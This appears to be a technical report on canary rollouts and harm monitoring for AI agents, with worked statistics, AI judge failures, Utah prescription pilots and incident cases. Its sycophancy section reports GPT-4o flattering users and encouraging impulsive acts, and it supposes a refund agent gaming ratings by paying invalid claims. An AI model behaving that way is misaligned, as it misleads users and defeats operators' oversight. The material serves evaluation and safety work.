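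Comparing the two versions can completely miss harm that spreads through spoiled records. Suppose the candidate handles a fraction f of N daily runs, and each of its runs leads, through spoiled records, to harm in s later runs on average. The candidate then causes sfN harmful runs a day. If those later runs are split between the two versions in proportion to their traffic, the rate of harm rises by sf in both groups, and the difference between them is zero.

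With s = 0.004 and f = 1%, both versions of the refund agent would show harm in 0.104% of runs, so the canary would pass. At full traffic the rate would be 0.5%, as bad as the faulty candidate in the earlier example. A larger canary share doesn't help the comparison, because the harm rate rises equally in both groups.

Interference can also make a candidate look better than it is. If stock is short and the candidate promises replacement items faster than the incumbent, the incumbent's customers will find none left. The candidate's customers will look well served, but this advantage will disappear at full traffic, when all customers compete for the same stock on equal terms.

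The usual remedy is to separate the records as well as the traffic. The operator gives the candidate whole tenants (customer organisations whose data is stored separately) or whole regions, so that each version reads mainly what it wrote. A coding agent can be given a separate repository or branch. For the refund agent, assigning runs by customer may be enough if each run touches only that customer's records, but a stock list or fraud filter shared by all customers would still let each version affect the other's runs.

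Separation makes the comparison less precise. *Designing Multi-Arm Experiments for Global Average Treatment Effects Under Partial Interference* (2021) reports an example from ordinary software. Facebook tested changes to video playback in two experiments, one that gave all of a user's videos the same treatment and one that assigned a treatment to each video separately. For the number of times playback stalled, the standard error, a measure of random uncertainty, was about three times larger with assignment by user. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample, so closing that gap would take roughly nine times as much data. But the results of assignment by video also differed systematically from those of assignment by user, in a pattern consistent with videos in the same session affecting one another, so the more precise estimate may have been of the wrong quantity.

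Having only a few large units can increase exposure further. Suppose the refund service has 20 regions of equal size and gives the candidate one of them at random. Even if the candidate is harmless, there is a 1 in 20 chance that its region has the most harm. Comparing regions alone therefore can't reduce the false-alarm probability below 5%, however many runs each region contains, and the operator wanted 1%. Two canary regions would meet that target, because a harmless candidate would have only a 1 in 190 chance of getting the pair with the most harm. But the canary share would then be 10%, and a bad refund agent would do harm in about 106 runs instead of 16.

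Data from before the rollout can recover some of the lost precision. Kuaishou's system checks that the groups were similar beforehand. When its usual correction doesn't apply, it can compare the change in one group with the change in the other, which removes differences that already existed. An operator can also label each record with the version that wrote it. If the incumbent does harm in a later run, staff can then check whether it relied on something the candidate wrote. This takes far fewer resources than separate regions, but it finds only the connections that someone investigates.

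### Limits on what the candidate can do

Traffic share is one of several ways to limit a canary. Lonkar also lists the tenants exposed, the classes of tools enabled, the number of tool calls, the permitted data domains, the running time and the resource budget. The refund agent's operator could let the candidate read orders but not identity documents, make one refund call per run, and pay no more than $50 without approval.

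Limits on calls and value cap the loss from each run. A 1% share keeps the number of runs low, but a single run can still lose a lot of money if the candidate pays the same customer in a loop. With one refund of at most $50 per run, a candidate that handles 3,140 runs before withdrawal can pay out no more than $157,000, even if every refund is wrong. At the bad candidate's expected rate of harm, the loss would be about $800. The operator should also cap the total for each customer, or the candidate could pay one customer $150 over three runs.

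Such limits are reliable only if the candidate can't get around them. Lonkar recommends fixed rules, such as a list of permitted tools, for limits that must not be broken, with trained classifiers only as an aid. A payment service that rejects any payment over $50 is more reliable than an instruction in the prompt not to pay more than that. The agents that run Kuaishou's experiments can change only the settings on a fixed list.

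Every limit also removes evidence. If the candidate can't pay more than $50, larger refunds become a segment with a canary share of zero, and no number of small refunds will show how the candidate would handle large ones. The control group needs the same restriction. Otherwise only the incumbent's results will include the large and difficult claims, and the candidate will look better than it is.

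Often the amount becomes clear only partway through a run, and the candidate then has to hand the case over. The operator should count such a run under the version that started it. Otherwise, if a candidate misread the customer and then handed the case over, the mistake would not appear in its results.

An agent's limits are part of its configuration, so raising a candidate's refund ceiling from $50 to $500 after the canary creates, strictly speaking, a new candidate. The new candidate needs its own canary for refunds between those amounts. When the higher ceiling is the change under test, the operator can't use the ceiling to contain the trial and has to rely on a small canary share or on human approval.

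Human approval is the tightest of these limits. If a person checks each refund before it is paid, most of a bad candidate's wrong refunds are rejected. The candidate would propose about six wrong refunds in 1,140 runs, and reviewers who caught 90% of them would let through fewer than one on average. Reviewers also give their verdict within minutes, so the label delay almost disappears. At three minutes per run, the review would take about 57 hours of staff time. The operator learns only about faults that reviewers can see, which may not include a refund of the wrong charge.

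### From shadow runs to irreversible actions

The operator can loosen these limits in stages, giving the candidate more dangerous actions as evidence accumulates. In the table, an action is reversible if the operator can restore the earlier state without help from the customer or another company. Store credit is reversible until the customer spends it, but a card refund isn't, because recalling the money depends on a bank.

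| Step | What the refund agent does | What the operator learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Chooses actions that the system blocks | Whether the first decision is sound | How customers and tools respond, and so most later steps |
| Draft | Writes a reply or refund for a person to approve | Whether trained staff would accept its work on live cases | Errors that staff overlook, and behaviour without review |
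| Reversible write | Grants store credit by itself | What its actions do in the real systems | Harm that appears after the credit is spent, and faults in the card-refund tool |
| Irreversible write | Sends card refunds and confirmation emails | How often it does lasting harm | Rare or slow harm, and harm that begins at a larger share |

Each step tests a different action, so the runs from one step don't count towards n* at the next. A candidate that has granted 5,000 store credits correctly may still use the card-refund tool wrongly on its first attempt. The operator can therefore start each step at a small share again, even if the candidate had a large share at the previous step.

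Not every change needs all four steps. Lonkar proposes sorting changes into tiers before testing, with new wording in the lowest tier and changes to financial workflows or external permissions in the highest. The tier determines the scope and length of the canary and the level of approval. The operator should fix the tier in advance, because after an encouraging week they may be tempted to reclassify the change as low-risk.

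Nubank's card-delivery agent also gained permissions in steps, but over successive versions rather than within one rollout. Gupta and colleagues describe a baseline version that could only search a knowledge base and transfer customers to staff. Later versions gained tools to look up customer data and track deliveries, and then to replace cards. Nubank doesn't let its agents make irrevocable decisions about credit, debt or spending limits.

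### Utah's acne prescriptions

A medical pilot in Utah uses a ladder of this kind with published thresholds. On October 5, 2026, the New York company Nolla Health began offering prescriptions that an AI system writes without a doctor's visit. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the system can choose among eight topical acne medicines. At first, a physician checks every prescription in advance. This advance check ends after 100 patients. The system then prescribes by itself for another 400, and a physician looks over those prescriptions each week. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

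*Frequently Asked Questions*, from Utah's Office of AI Policy, gives the conditions for pilots of this type. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. To move to the next stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", which are rules that exclude patients such as minors, pregnant women and people with severe acne. If it misses a benchmark, it stays at its current stage. The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the pilot then returns to full physician review.

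Unlike a traffic canary, the Utah pilot has Nolla's AI handle every eligible patient from the start and increases only the AI's independence. The pilot also has no randomly chosen control group of patients whom doctors treat as usual, so the state can measure how often physicians agree with the AI but not whether its patients do better or worse than they otherwise would have.

The counts are small for what they have to establish. An AI whose prescriptions physicians would reject 8% of the time has about an 18% chance of reaching 95% agreement over 100 cases. The hard stops are harder to verify, because only patients who should trigger one can show whether the AI misses them. If ten of the first 100 patients should, an AI that misses a quarter of such patients on average could still catch all ten. Nolla also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, its medical adviser told KSL in *Utah pilot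 lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

A 95% threshold is also meaningful only relative to how often doctors agree with one another. In early data from Doctronic, an AI that renews existing prescriptions in Utah, the State of Utah found that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed among themselves. A threshold above that level would mostly measure differences between doctors.

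Under the monthly checks, a wrong prescription has as little as a 10% chance of review unless someone reports a problem. At that rate, it takes ten times as many prescriptions to gather the same evidence from the checks alone as it would under full review, just as it would for a segment with a tenth of the traffic. So low a review rate may be acceptable for acne creams, where Nolla's chief executive expects redness, dryness or peeling at worst in most cases. It would be a poor choice for drugs whose side effects are dangerous and easy to mistake for something else. Utah's Office of AI Policy is likewise less willing to select pilots for uses whose harm is severe or hard to undo.

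Loosening by count, unlike loosening by date, can happen too quickly. If the service is popular, 500 patients could use it within days, before a slow side effect has had time to appear in any of them. A minimum period at each stage would prevent this.

Doctronic's pilot in Utah originally moved to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total. A rarely used group of drugs could have lost its full review after only a handful of cases, so the state now requires 250 prescriptions in each medication group. A group that makes up 2% of renewals will reach that number only after about 12,500 renewals overall.

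## When harm becomes visible: signals, delays and three documented failures

The figure of 1,140 runs for the refund agent applies only if every harmful run produces a report and no clean run does, and no real signal is that accurate. The operator can choose among several signals, but one that lowers n* often lengthens the label delay.

### Signals from fastest to slowest

The delays in the table are rough guesses for the refund agent.

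| Signal | Delay | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool errors and rule checks | Seconds | Failed calls, duplicate payments, amounts over a limit | Permitted actions that are wrong for this customer |
| AI judge | Minutes | False statements and other faults within one reply | Errors that show only across several turns or in the records |
| Human review of a sample | Hours to a day | Errors of judgement | Runs outside the sample, and whatever reviewers overlook |
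| Complaints | Days | Harm that customers notice and mind | Harm they don't notice, and overpayments |
| Payment disputes and accounts | Weeks | Money that went to the wrong place | Harm other than lost money |

A rule check is a fixed program that compares an action with the operator's records, such as whether a refund exceeds the original payment. An AI judge is a language model that reads the transcript of a run and passes or fails it. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared the two on 2,160 conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service. Two people labelled 120 of the conversations and confirmed 11 in which the agent changed a record although the policy required it to refuse. A rule check that tested only whether the task called for a change, and whether one occurred, caught all 11. The judge passed at least ten of them, even when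 it had the policy document. In one, the agent cancelled a reservation against policy, but the judge detected no problem because the conversation ended smoothly.

A stronger judge still passed six of the 11. When given the policy document, it caught all 11, but it also failed most of the conversations in which the agent had acted correctly. The first judge's consistency didn't show that it was accurate either. It gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it assessed a conversation twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2% of conversations.

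The comparison overstates how well the rule check would work in a live service, because the benchmark specifies whether each task calls for a change, information that a live service lacks. The check would also miss the error if an agent owed a customer a refund but refunded the wrong charge. An operator can write rules that rely only on its own records, such as a ban on refunding the same charge twice, but these cover only faults that someone anticipated.

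Even when a judge detects a fault, the operator may not be alerted. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines the judge built into a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. The test conversations were generated and included more difficult cases than real traffic would. In one batch of 100, human review confirmed 23 defects and the automatic gate flagged none. Yet in a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. Its scoring form had only three categories, and it put 113 of the 114 notes about order confirmation or the cart under "brand voice". The gate didn't use the judge's scores anyway, and responded only to hangs and a few fixed assertions.

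The judge was weakest on faults that a reader can see only by comparing several turns. For example, a customer asks the price of a coffee, asks two questions about caffeine, and then says "confirm my order", but the agent has lost track of which order that was. The agent's final reply looks fine by itself. Refunding the wrong charge is a similar fault, because the evidence is in an earlier lookup, not in the message to the customer.

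Human reviewers do better, but they also miss many defects. In the same work, two people independently checked 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in nine, but they agreed on only eight. Nearly all the disagreements were real defects that one of them had missed. Reviewing only a sample also delays evidence of harm, as in Utah's monthly checks.

Reviewers' mistakes also affect the judge's measured accuracy, because operators measure it against human labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that the resulting error rates describe agreement with the reviewers rather than with the truth. An operator who knows how often reviewers err can correct for this if the judge and the reviewers err independently. For the refund agent they probably don't, because a wrong charge with the same amount as the right one would fool both.

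Customers' ratings arrive quickly but can be worthless as a sign of harm. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), three people rated 150 conversations between agents and simulated customers. The agent had failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfying, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so a good rating was no evidence of success. The raters were reading transcripts, whereas a real customer eventually finds out whether the money arrived. A complaint several days later is therefore better evidence than a rating at the end of the chat, although a customer who receives too much money has little reason to complain.

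Payment disputes and the company's accounts show financial harm more reliably, but far too late to serve as the alarm. If labels take 30 days to arrive, a candidate at a 1% share handles 30,000 runs in that time, and a bad candidate does harm in about 150 of them. The operator can still use late records to check the faster signals. For example, if half of the runs that led to disputes had passed the judge, the judge misses about half of that kind of harm.

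### What a weak detector costs

Suppose the operator relies on a judge that flags 60% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. The test now counts flags instead of harms, so the operator has to convert the harm rates into flag rates. If s is the fraction of harmful runs that the detector flags, w the fraction of clean runs that it wrongly flags, and p the true rate of harm, the detector flags a fraction

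q = w + (s − w) × p

of all runs. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses this conversion to turn a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the rate that a judge reports, and estimates s and w from a small set of runs with reliable labels. For the refund agent, the two flag rates are

Incumbent: 0.01 + 0.59 × 0.001 = 0.01059

Bad candidate: 0.01 + 0.59 × 0.005 = 0.01295

Putting these in place of p0 and p1 in the earlier formula gives

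KL(0.01295, 0.01059) = 0.01295 ln(0.01295/0.01059) + 0.98705 ln(0.98705/0.98941) ≈ 0.000248

n* ≈ 4.61 / 0.000248 ≈ 18,600

That is 16 times as many runs as with perfect reports. The detector flags about 13 of every 1,000 runs from the bad candidate and between 10 and 11 of every 1,000 from the incumbent, so the candidate does harm five times as often but is flagged only 22% more often. At a 1% share with the same two-day delay, the bad candidate would stay in service for almost 21 days instead of three and do harm in about 103 runs instead of 16.

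Most of the increase comes from the false flags, as the same calculation shows for other detectors.

| Harmful runs flagged, s | Clean runs wrongly flagged, w | Evidence requirement, n* |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1,140 |
| 60% | 0% | 1,900 |
| 60% | 0.1% | 3,600 |
| 100% | 1% | 7,100 |
| 60% | 1% | 18,600 |

Missing 40% of harmful runs hurts detection much less than wrongly flagging one clean run in 100, because even the bad candidate has 199 clean runs for every harmful one. An operator with a detector like this should therefore reduce false flags first.

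One way to do that, which takes little staff time, is to have staff check every run that the judge flags. At a 1% share, the bad candidate produces about 13 flagged runs a day, which take about 40 minutes to check at three minutes each. If the staff dismiss all the false flags, n* falls from 18,600 to 1,900. They also need to check a sample of flagged runs from the control group, or the comparison will be unfair. This doesn't catch harm that the judge never flags.

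A weak detector can still be the better choice if it is fast. Suppose the judge reports within minutes and the operator can withdraw the candidate within an hour, while accurate reports and the response to them take the usual two days. The exposure formula then gives:

| Canary share | Exposure with the fast, weak judge | Exposure with slow, accurate reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18,600 | 3,140 |
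| 10% | 19,000 | 21,100 |
| 50% | 20,600 | 101,100 |

An operator limits the damage better by waiting for accurate reports when the canary share is below about 9%, and by acting on a mediocre but immediate signal when it is above that. In practice an operator can watch both signals and split the false-alarm probability between them.

### When the judge favours the candidate

The calculation above assumes that the detector makes the same errors with both versions, but changing an agent can also change the judge's error rate. Suppose the new refund agent writes clearer explanations, so that the judge wrongly flags only 0.76% of its clean runs instead of 1%. The judge will then flag about 1.06% of runs from each version. Because the flag rates are equal, extra traffic won't reveal that the candidate does five times as much harm. Conversely, a harmless candidate with a false-flag rate of 1.24%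 would look as harmful as the bad one.

Shifts far larger than a quarter of a percentage point occur between real versions. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) examined the fixes that 35 coding agents submitted for 250 real software issues, and used the projects' own tests to decide which fixes worked. The three judges, which saw the issue and the fix but no test results, typically accepted between 40% and 66% of the failed fixes. On the same issues, they accepted failed fixes from the better half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the worse half. In one upgrade, the true success rate fell by 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from no change, while the success rates measured by two of the judges rose by 8.0 and 9.6 points. An operator who trusts such a judge will tend to conclude that the newer version is better.

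Li found that using a judge's error rates on the incumbent to correct its verdicts on the candidate raised the average error in comparing two versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The correction subtracts the rate at which the judge accepts bad work, then divides by the difference between its acceptance rates for good and bad work. That difference was typically between 0.2 and 0.4 for these judges, so the division multiplied any remaining bias by roughly three to five.

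A judge can also be biased against a candidate. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three judges of web-browsing agents. The judges recognised 84–88% of successful runs among the shortest third but only 18–48% among the longest, although length may not have been the cause. If a refund candidate makes an extra call to verify each charge, a similar judge might mark it down for those calls.

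Lonkar proposes recalibrating the judge for every candidate. The operator freezes the candidate and draws two separate random samples of tasks, which both versions carry out. The judge scores both versions on the first sample, and the average difference is the candidate's apparent improvement. On the second sample, both the judge and a more trustworthy procedure, such as a fixed check or a panel of reviewers, score the two versions. For each task in this sample, the operator subtracts the trusted difference from the judge's difference, and the average of the results estimates how much the judge favours the candidate. The operator then subtracts this estimated bias and a margin for sampling error in both samples from the apparent improvement. The candidate passes only if the remainder is above a threshold fixed in advance.

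Lonkar tested the rule in a simulation, not on a deployed agent. Each of 3,000 simulated campaigns had ten candidates, each equally likely to be harmful or beneficial. Harmful candidates were worse than the incumbent by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the judge overrated every candidate by 0.25, so harmful ones appeared better by 0.15. The rule accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 campaigns without calibration and in none with it. This contrast depends on the numbers chosen. When the judge overrated candidates by only 0.10, harmful ones appeared no better than the incumbent, and the uncalibrated rule also rejected them.

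The simulation also shows how calibration can fail. In one variant, the judge overrated candidates by 0.25 on the tasks that decided acceptance but by only 0.05 on the calibration tasks, and the calibrated rule accepted a harmful candidate in every campaign. Something similar could easily happen with refunds if staff calibrate the judge on ordinary claims, because they are plentiful, but the judge mainly misjudges foreign-currency claims.

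Under Lonkar's planning formula, calibrating a judge to resolve a difference of 0.10 takes about 68,000 tasks for the first candidate and more for each later one. The number of tasks grows with the inverse square of the difference. The bad refund agent's harm rate exceeds the incumbent's by only 0.004, so the same formula would require about 42 million tasks. The formula assumes the worst possible variation between tasks. Rare harm varies much less, so a formula that accounted for this would require far fewer tasks. Even so, an operator can't expect to calibrate a judge for rare harm with a few hundred labels. On live traffic, each task goes to only one version, so the operator also has to measure the judge's errors separately for the candidate and the control group.

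Random human review is a more practical protection during a canary. Ameur and colleagues start with an estimate j, based on the judge's verdict, of the probability that a run succeeded. The same method works for harm. If staff don't review the run, it counts as j. If they do, it counts as

j + (y − j)/π

where y is 1 if the reviewer finds harm and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability, fixed beforehand, that staff would review this run. If they review one in ten of the runs that the judge passed, each harmful one they find stands for about ten. The average over all runs is then correct in the long run however bad the judge is, provided the reviewers are right.

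In a partly synthetic benchmark of four agents, correcting the judge with a single pair of error rates left a bias of up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. Random review kept the bias below 0.3 points. The benchmark measured success rates, which are much easier to estimate than rare harm. In a 1% canary of the refund agent, the judge misses about two harmful runs a day, and reviewers who check a tenth of the unflagged runs have an 81% chance of seeing neither. Random review will reveal a biased judge over several weeks, but it can't replace the alarm. The benchmark paper recommends reviewing a larger share of the runs whose outcome is uncertain and giving every other run a minimum chance of review. For refunds, this could mean reviewing every flagged run and one in 20 of the rest.

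### Three failures that reached users

AI companies rarely publish what happened between a harmful change and its reversal. Three accounts that give dates are Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). All three accounts concern the quality of the models' work, and none includes a count of harmful actions.

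| Failure | Start | Share affected | Main signal | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: routing error | August 5, 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour | User reports | Fix on September 4, after 30 days |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | March 4, 2026 | Users who kept the default, number unpublished | User feedback | April 7, after 34 days |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | March 26, 2026 | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour, number unpublished | User reports | April 10, after 15 days |
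| Claude Code: limits on length | April 16, 2026 | Unpublished | Broader evaluations | April 20, after 4 days |
| OpenAI: sycophantic GPT-4o | April 24, 2025 | A small test group, then GPT-4o in ChatGPT generally | User feedback and internal signals | Rollback from April 28, complete after about 5 days |

#### Anthropic's routing error

In August 2025, Anthropic accidentally began sending some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming version with a longer context window. For 24 days this resembled a canary, with a faulty configuration handling 0.8% of requests, but no alarm went off. On August 29 a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers, and two days later the share peaked at 16%.

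Anthropic could hardly tell the first complaints from normal variation in feedback, probably because so few requests were affected. If a misrouted request were five times as likely as a normal one to cause a complaint, total complaints would rise by about 3% with 0.8% of requests affected, and by 64% with 16% affected. Counting complaints separately for misrouted and normal requests, as in a planned canary, would have shown the fivefold difference, but Anthropic had no clear way to connect complaints to particular changes. Even when complaints spiked on August 29, it didn't immediately suspect the load balancing.

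The company's usual process includes benchmarks, spot checks and small canary groups. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. These rules protect users, but they mean an operator can't assume its staff will be allowed to read a random sample of runs.

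Two more bugs appeared on August 25 and 26, so different users saw different symptoms. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and it lasted until September 2. A rule-based check can find that kind of fault within minutes, and Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Anthropic began rolling out the routing fix on September 4 but didn't finish on its own platform until September 16.

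#### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code edits files, so this case is closer to mutating actions, though Anthropic reports a loss of quality rather than damaged files. Three changes affected different slices of traffic on different schedules, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March 2026, but at first neither its evaluations nor internal use reproduced the problems.

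The first change lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. Anthropic considered this a good tradeoff, but users disagreed. The test results were roughly accurate, but Anthropic gave too little weight to the loss of intelligence.

The second was a bug that cleared Claude's old reasoning at every turn for the rest of a session if the user had resumed it after more than an hour. The program should have cleared the reasoning only once, to save costs. The bug made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed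 more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

A canary could easily have missed this bug as well, because averaging over all sessions would have diluted its effect on resumed ones. But the bug also stopped Claude Code from reusing stored input, which can be counted automatically. Anthropic believes this is why users complained that they were reaching their usage limits too soon. Comparing stored-input use between the old and new versions would probably have shown the fault well before any judgement of the agent's work did.

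The third change was a prompt instruction for Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in its final answer, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic had tested it internally for several weeks and found no loss of quality. During the investigation, the company removed lines from the prompt to see what each did and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic immediately reverted the change. It has promised broader evaluations, longer observation periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might reduce intelligence.

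#### OpenAI's sycophantic update

OpenAI tested its GPT-4o update on a small share of users before launch. In this A/B test, it looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The test users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good judgement, and it launched the update based on the users' response. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

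OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on a Thursday and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. It began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time and that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

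The ratings were also weak evidence because OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the signals used to train the update, then tested it with the same kind of data. A model trained to win approval will do well in a test of approval, whether or not it has become more useful. This case doesn't involve mutating actions, since the update changed only what ChatGPT said, but a refund agent could win good ratings in the same way by paying invalid claims.

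### Too few runs or the wrong measure

If the same comparison would eventually have shown the difference with unlimited traffic, the canary had too few runs, and making it larger or longer would have helped. Otherwise, the operator was measuring the wrong thing.

OpenAI's case is the clearest example of measuring the wrong thing. Testing on more users would have made the positive result more convincing. A direct test for sycophancy would have been a better measure, and OpenAI has since added one to its release process. The expert testers had noticed something the ratings couldn't show, and OpenAI now says it will block a launch over such doubts even when the A/B results are good.

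Complaints were a usable signal of the routing error, but nobody had counted them by server type. If Anthropic had done so, 0.8% of the requests to a widely used model would probably have been more than enough to reveal the error, so a lack of traffic doesn't explain why it went unnoticed either.

The first evaluations of the length limits in Claude Code may have contained the wrong tasks, too few tasks, or both. If the 3% drop means that the share of solved tasks fell from, say, 70% to 67%, the formula for n* gives about 2,200 runs. A suite of a few hundred tasks would often miss such a change even if they were the right tasks. A popular coding agent handles 2,200 runs very quickly, but the operator then needs a reliable way to tell which runs succeeded.

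The bug in resumed sessions is hard to detect mainly because the canary handles too few of these sessions. Like the foreign-currency customers, they need a separate count and either more time or a larger canary share.

Before the canary starts, an operator can test whether its signals detect harm by running a deliberately degraded version of the agent. Bodhwani and colleagues did this offline, for example by cutting an agent's limits on length and steps. Its true success rate fell from 66% to 5%, but satisfaction scores barely changed, and one conversation that broke off mid-task received the highest human rating of any degraded version, 4.6 out of 7. Scores from a judge that had the company's policy and the agent's tool calls fell more, from 0.54 to 0.21. A simple check of whether the conversation had reached its end detected this kind of damage at no cost, though it would not detect an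 agent that completes the conversation but refunds the wrong charge.

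## Testing continuously for harm while the share changes

To stop a bad candidate quickly, the operator has to check its results often. But ordinary significance tests are designed for a single check, and repeating them every hour produces too many false alarms. Raising the canary share during the test can also make a harmless candidate look dangerous or a dangerous one look harmless.

### Why hourly tests give false alarms

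A significance test at the 1% level gives a false alarm for at most 1% of harmless candidates if the operator runs it once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. If the operator runs it every hour and stops at the first significant result, a harmless candidate has to pass every test, so the false alarm rate can exceed 1%. Harmful events cluster by chance, and an hourly check will often fall just after a cluster.

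Suppose the refund agent's operator runs an exact test every hour at a 1% canary share. Over three days, a candidate no worse than the incumbent has a 3.4% chance of setting off the alarm instead of 1%. If the hourly tests went on indefinitely, a false alarm would become almost certain.

The problem is worse for measurements that every run produces, such as response time. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports a simulation of 100 comparisons between two identical groups, tested at the 5% level after each new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests gave false alarms in 64 and 57 comparisons, while a sequential test, which allows for repeated checks, gave none. The three researchers work at Netflix, where they had seen developers repeat ordinary tests during canaries of conventional software.

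### Wald's test on the refund agent

Wald's test, the basis for the estimate of n*, stays valid however often the operator checks. It works like a series of bets. The operator starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on every run that the candidate is bad. A harmful run multiplies the money by 0.005/0.001, or 5, and a clean run multiplies it by 0.995/0.999, or about 0.996. If the candidate is really no worse than the incumbent, the average multiplier is

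0.001 × 5 + 0.999 × (0.995/0.999) = 1

so the bets are fair. A gambler who starts with $1, makes only fair bets and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching $100. This result is called Ville's inequality. The operator can therefore check after every run and raise the alarm at $100, and the probability of a false alarm will never exceed 1%.

The test's running score is the logarithm of this money, so each harmful run adds ln 5, or 1.61, and the alarm goes off at ln 100, or 4.61. A third harmful run triggers it only if there have been fewer than about 55 clean runs. In this invented example, the fifth does:

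| Harmful run | Position among the candidate's runs | Score | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120 | 1.13 | $3.10 |
| Second | 310 | 1.98 | $7.27 |
| Third | 540 | 2.67 | $14.50 |
| Fourth | 700 | 3.65 | $38.30 |
| Fifth | 850 | 4.66 | $105 |

A long clean record can delay a later alarm. A harmless candidate's score falls by about 0.0024 per run on average, so after 3,000 runs it is near −7.2. If a fault then appears, perhaps because a larger share overloads the payment system, detecting it takes about 2,900 more runs instead of 1,140. The operator can avoid this delay by resetting the score to zero whenever the share rises, but each reset gives a harmless candidate another chance to set off the alarm. With five stages, the operator could allow a false-alarm probability of 0.2% at each, which raises n* to about 1,530.

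### Uber's test for an increase of unknown size

Wald's test requires the operator to name the bad rate in advance. The system that Zhao and colleagues built at Uber for ordinary app features uses a mixture version, which averages the evidence over many possible differences between the two versions. The weights follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ, so small differences count most. The result is a confidence interval for the true difference:

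d ± √[ (V(V + τ)/τ) × (−2 ln α − ln(V/(V + τ))) ]

Here d is the candidate's average minus the control group's. V, the variance of that difference, is the sum of the two groups' variances, each divided by that group's number of observations. The alarm goes off when the interval no longer contains zero.

With α = 0.01, Zhao and colleagues' approximation gives an average of about 4,270 runs in each group for Uber's system to detect the bad refund agent, compared with 1,140 runs for Wald's test. Most of the difference arises because Uber's system estimates the incumbent's rate from a control group no larger than the candidate's, while Wald's test takes that rate as known. Most of the rest comes from not knowing the size of the increase. The figure of 4,270 is rough because the approximation treats the averages as normally distributed. That is reasonable for the main metric in Uber's trials,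 which averaged 0.7, but not for five harmful runs in 1,000.

The test detects a difference fastest when τ is the square of that difference, but the operator doesn't know the difference in advance. Uber therefore sets τ from the data, at about 3.84 times V for a 5% test. If Uber updates τ as data arrive, the interval always extends 3.09 standard errors either side of d. The test is then an ordinary significance test with a stricter threshold, and it loses its guarantee against false alarms over unlimited time. In the simulations behind this choice, the system made 200 checks, so an operator who plans to check for much longer should fix τ beforehand.

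Correlated runs cause further false alarms if the test treats them as independent. Uber corrects V with a method called the delete-a-group jackknife. The system divides users at random into R groups, calculates the average R times, leaving out a different group each time, and estimates the variance of the average as

((R − 1)/R) × Σ (average without group r − overall average)²

If a few users account for much of the harm, leaving out their groups changes the average a lot, which makes the estimated variance larger. The system needs to store only totals for each group, so the correction is fast enough for live monitoring.

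Zhao and colleagues tested this with ten groups on a week of real data, making 168 hourly checks on three metrics. The correction kept false alarms below the 5% target, which they exceeded without it. The test detected an artificial 5% change about as often with this correction as with two slower ones.

For the refund agent, ten groups would give a crude estimate, because with only five harmful runs, at least five of the groups will contain none. The groups also have to match the source of the correlation. If the agent misreads one shop's receipts, its errors will spread across many customers, so the operator should group runs by shop.

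### Anytime-valid methods since then

Statisticians now call a test anytime-valid if it remains valid at every check. Most such tests generalise the bet in Wald's test. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (Lindon, 2026) defines an e-process as a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if there is no real difference, whatever the stopping rule. The operator raises the alarm when the e-process reaches 1/α.

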